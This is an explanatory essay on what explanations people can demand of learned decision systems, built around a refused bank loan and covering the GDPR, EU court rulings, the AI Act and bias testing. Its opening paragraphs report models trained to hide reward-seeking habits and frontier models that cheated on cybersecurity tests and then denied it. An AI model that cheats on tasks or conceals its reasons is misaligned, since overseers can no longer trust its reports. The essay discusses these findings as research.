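Researchers can test models more thoroughly than they can test people. They can ask for the same report in ten fresh conversations, as Plunkett and colleagues did, and the model won't remember the others. They can also give a model random preferences, so they know in advance roughly what an accurate report would contain.

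Training can also make a model's reports less accurate. Researchers taught one model about habits that a scoring system was supposed to reward, such as ending a poem with an extra verse about the poem itself. They then trained the model to show some of these habits and penalised it for mentioning what the scoring system supposedly rewarded. The model learned to show the habits and not to reveal the reason when asked.

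A denial is therefore hard to interpret. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that five leading models all cheated on cybersecurity tasks in AISI's tests, and that most would not admit it when asked. When Claude wrongly described how it did addition, it may have had no way of reporting the actual process. But cheating consists of actions, which a model can often reread in the same conversation, so a lack of access to its own workings is a less likely explanation for the denials.

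Researchers could check the model's silence about its hidden habits against its internal workings. They found a pattern that represented the scoring system's preferences and was active in all 100 short conversations they tried. When they suppressed this pattern and related ones, the chance that the model would begin the extra verse fell from about 48% to 12%.

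## What explanations should people ask of learned systems?

Suppose Maria applies for a bank loan and a learned system refuses her. She asks why, and the bank replies that her debts are too high. That may be the real reason, or it may only sound plausible, like the reasons the shoppers gave for choosing a pair of stockings.

In a 2017 talk in Sydney, Peter Norvig, then Google's research director, used a refused loan as an example. According to Computerworld's *Google's research chief questions value of 'Explainable AI'*, he said that people make a decision first and come up with an explanation when asked, and that the explanation may not be true. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, made a similar point in 2018. If people's own explanations are unreliable, it may seem unfair to expect better ones from a machine.

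### The double-standard argument

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, agree that explanations matter but worry that people hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard, possibly because they overestimate how well humans can explain their own decisions. A loan officer could tell Maria that her debts were too high. But the officer probably couldn't say why she gave them so much weight, and she might not know that Maria's scruffy coat had also put her off. If the bank accepts such an incomplete explanation from its staff, the argument goes, it should accept one from a machine.

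The philosopher Alex John London reached a similar conclusion about medicine in 2019. He thinks that where people know little about causes, careful testing matters more than an explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieves pain. Surgeons removed far more tissue than necessary from women with breast cancer because of a plausible theory that this would stop the disease from coming back. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false.

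*“Just” accuracy?* (2022), a reply to London, accepts that doctors often can't say why a treatment works, but argues that fairness still demands an explanation when a system helps decide who gets scarce medical resources. Maria is in a similar position to a patient who doesn't get a hospital bed. She wants to know whether the bank's system was right about her, even if it is right 95% of the time.

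One reason to ask more of a machine than of a loan officer is that people can fill in much of what another person leaves out. Maria can guess what else might have influenced a loan officer, such as a bad mood or a prejudice. In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill argues that the hidden part of human decision-making is much the same from person to person and changes slowly, whereas learned systems have different data and aims and may go wrong in ways nobody has seen before. He worries about new forms of discrimination and even about systems that could destroy humanity. But he accepts that the difference would disappear if there were only one kind of AI and people had watched it long enough to find it as predictable as a person.

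Giving a reason can also change what a person does next. Johansson's group later found that people who had explained a choice they never made tended to make that choice when asked again. A loan officer who invents a reason for refusing a loan, such as the applicant's debt, may start to apply it, and her colleagues will object if she then lends to someone who owes more. A separate program that writes explanations does not change the system that makes the decisions.

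In *The Machines Learn But We Don't*, a reply to Norvig, Peng (2017) adds that we have established ways to hold people responsible for their decisions. When a machine makes the decision, people disagree about whether to blame the company that sold it, the developers or the data scientists. A law could make a bank responsible for its system's decisions, but the bank would then need a way to find out what the system had done.

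A learned system's mistakes also spread further. Suppose one loan officer in fifty wrongly turns down everyone who has recently moved house. If 100,000 such people apply in a year, those officers will turn down about 2,000, most of whom could get a loan by asking somebody else. A single system with the same fault would turn down all 100,000. A supreme court's mistake can affect a whole country too, so this is a reason to ask more of any decision-maker with that much reach.

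The most practical reason is that a machine is easier to test. The bank can run a learned system on Maria's application a thousand times, with a different small change each time.

### Explanations from a second model

Norvig suggested that developers might train one system to make decisions and another to explain them. The explanations can then have little to do with the decisions. Computerworld mentions a program that explained in words how an image-recognition system had reached its answers. Its developers said the explanations "do not necessarily have to align with the system's reasoning process".

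A more careful method is to fit a simple formula to what the first system does. Suppose that the bank approves any application that scores at least 60, and that Maria scored 54. The bank changes her application slightly, many times over, and finds that the scores nearly match

score = 54 − 3*d* + *i*

where *d* is the change in her debts and *i* is the change in her yearly income, both in thousands of pounds. So if she paid off £2,000, she would score 60 and get the loan.

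This is much better than a plausible story because the bank can check it against the system. It still isn't a fully faithful explanation, since it gives each factor's effect without the steps that produced it. It may also be badly wrong about someone with no debts or ten times Maria's income. HealthExec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’* quotes a paper by Boris Babic and colleagues, who stress that the opaque system "remains the basis" for the decisions.

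Peng asks why people don't just use a simpler model if it can predict the result. That is a good question when one simple formula works for every applicant, and Rudin's readable models are one answer. But the bank may need a different formula for each kind of applicant, and thousands of formulas would not make a simple model. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that approximations are still useful because they can help doctors understand what a system does and make more accurate decisions with it.

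### Contesting a decision

Lipton points out that someone in Maria's position might want to overturn the decision if it rested on a mistake, or to make a stronger application next time. To do either, she needs to know what information the bank used and how it affected the decision.

Suppose the bank's records include a £3,000 card debt that Maria has already repaid. The bank can correct the record and run the system again. If her score rises from 54 to 63, the mistake is why she was refused the loan. The bank can find this out without understanding the inside of the system, so this kind of outside analysis serves her best. If the system is a language model, the bank could also ask it to explain the refusal, but its answer might only be the usual reason for refusing loans.

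The bank can still mislead Maria by leaving things out. Under the formula, she would get the loan if she earned £6,000 more, and perhaps also if she lived in a different postcode. If the bank mentions only her income, its explanation is true, but she won't learn that her postcode may have counted against her, which she might most want to challenge.

A case of this kind reached the EU's Court of Justice. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain facts about her equal weight.

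She also received a score. The Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) recounts that a Vienna court saw clear signs that the firm's information was false, because it showed her credit as very good while the actual assessment had rated her not creditworthy.

In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that people in her position have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, in a concise and understandable form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The 200-page book of the digit recogniser's numbers would therefore fail, although it leaves nothing out. A convincing story would also fail if it didn't describe what the system actually did.

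The Court's reason was that people can't properly contest a decision they don't understand. The Court of Justice's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says it could be appropriate to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. Maria's bank did this when it ran the system again.

Checking such an explanation is harder. An expert in the Vienna case thought the woman should also get a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, calculated by the same rule, so she could check whether the firm's account was accurate. But such a list may contain other people's data or trade secrets. If a company believes it does, the ruling requires the company to give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

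### The AI Act's right to explanation

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a separate right to explanation. It covers decisions that seriously affect someone and that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. The organisation must clearly explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right can help when a loan officer makes the final decision, whereas the right in the Austrian case covers fully automated decisions.

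It isn't clear whether Maria could use Article 86 yet. The Act began to apply generally on 2 August 2026. According to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), an amendment that July kept this date, except for provisions with their own dates. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the amendment moved the date to 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems in fields such as employment and access to essential services.

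SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* explains that the postponed requirements are in Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in another chapter, which suggests that it has applied since August 2026. But the postponed sections include the rules that define a high-risk system, so a bank could argue that the right in Article 86 has no effect until December 2027. Meanwhile, people can rely on the GDPR, which the AI Act leaves in force.

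### Finding a fault

Norvig said that if he were refused a loan for lack of collateral (property that secures a loan), he couldn't tell from the explanation whether the real reason was his skin colour. He would look at the system's decisions in a wide variety of cases, because a bias can show up across many decisions even if no single one reveals it.

Maria's bank could take 300 applications at random, change only the applicant's name to one more common in another ethnic group, and run each application again. If the name affected 1% of decisions, the chance of seeing no change in 300 would be

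0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

so a clean result would be good evidence that names affect fewer than 1% of decisions. Asking a language model whether it had discriminated would be much weaker evidence, since models sometimes deny what they have done.

The test would miss a system that ignored names but used postcodes as a rough guide to ethnicity. Somebody has to think of each test, and looking inside a system can reveal a problem that nobody thought to test for. For example, the pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low-risk would have passed a test against the hospital's records, because those patients had died less often. Bank records are also limited, because they show which borrowers repaid their loans but not whether the people the bank turned down would have repaid theirs.

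Testing is therefore usually the best way to find faults that people already suspect, while outside analysis, to the extent it is possible, is better for finding faults they don't suspect. Repairing a fault also requires knowing where it is. When Lion Air Flight 610 crashed, killing 189 people, a control program had pushed the plane's nose down because a faulty sensor gave the wrong angle. "The nose seemed too high" would correctly explain why the program did this, but it wouldn't tell an engineer that the program relied on a single sensor.

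### Predicting new cases

The bank also wants to know how well the system will work next year. The best evidence is a test on recent applications that the system didn't learn from. Asking a language model what it would do with an imaginary applicant is less useful, because the bank could give it the application and see what it does.

A test is only a good guide if next year's applicants resemble this year's, and explanations can change how people apply. Lipton gives the example of FICO, an American credit-scoring company that uses a simple statistical method partly because people can interpret the result. But applicants can manipulate some of the factors. Someone who owes £2,000 on a card with a £4,000 limit is using 50% of her credit. If the card company raises the limit to £8,000, she is using 25%, though she owes the same amount. If many people get their limits raised, a low percentage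 becomes a less reliable sign that someone will repay.

An outside analysis can show the bank what to test, but it can't replace the testing. If the system relies heavily on this percentage, the bank should check how well the percentage predicts repayment by people whose limits have recently gone up. It may have to wait several years to find out.

### Learning something new

People can learn from these models. Jacobsen adopted the soybean rules a computer had found, and the grandmasters seem to have picked up ideas from AlphaZero, so Peng goes too far in thinking that Norvig's approach amounts to admitting that people learn nothing from them. In both cases, people learned from rules or examples that researchers had taken from the system, so outside analysis of it is the best place to start.

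It is only a start, because a system can predict well from something that isn't a cause. If people who have had the same bank account for many years are more likely to repay, the system may count a new account against Maria. But opening the account earlier wouldn't have made her any better at repaying a loan.

To find out whether a budgeting course helps people repay, the bank would have to offer it to a random half of its borrowers and compare the two groups. A language model's account of its own decisions might be a good source of ideas for such experiments. It wouldn't matter much if the account were false, because the experiment would test only whether the course works.
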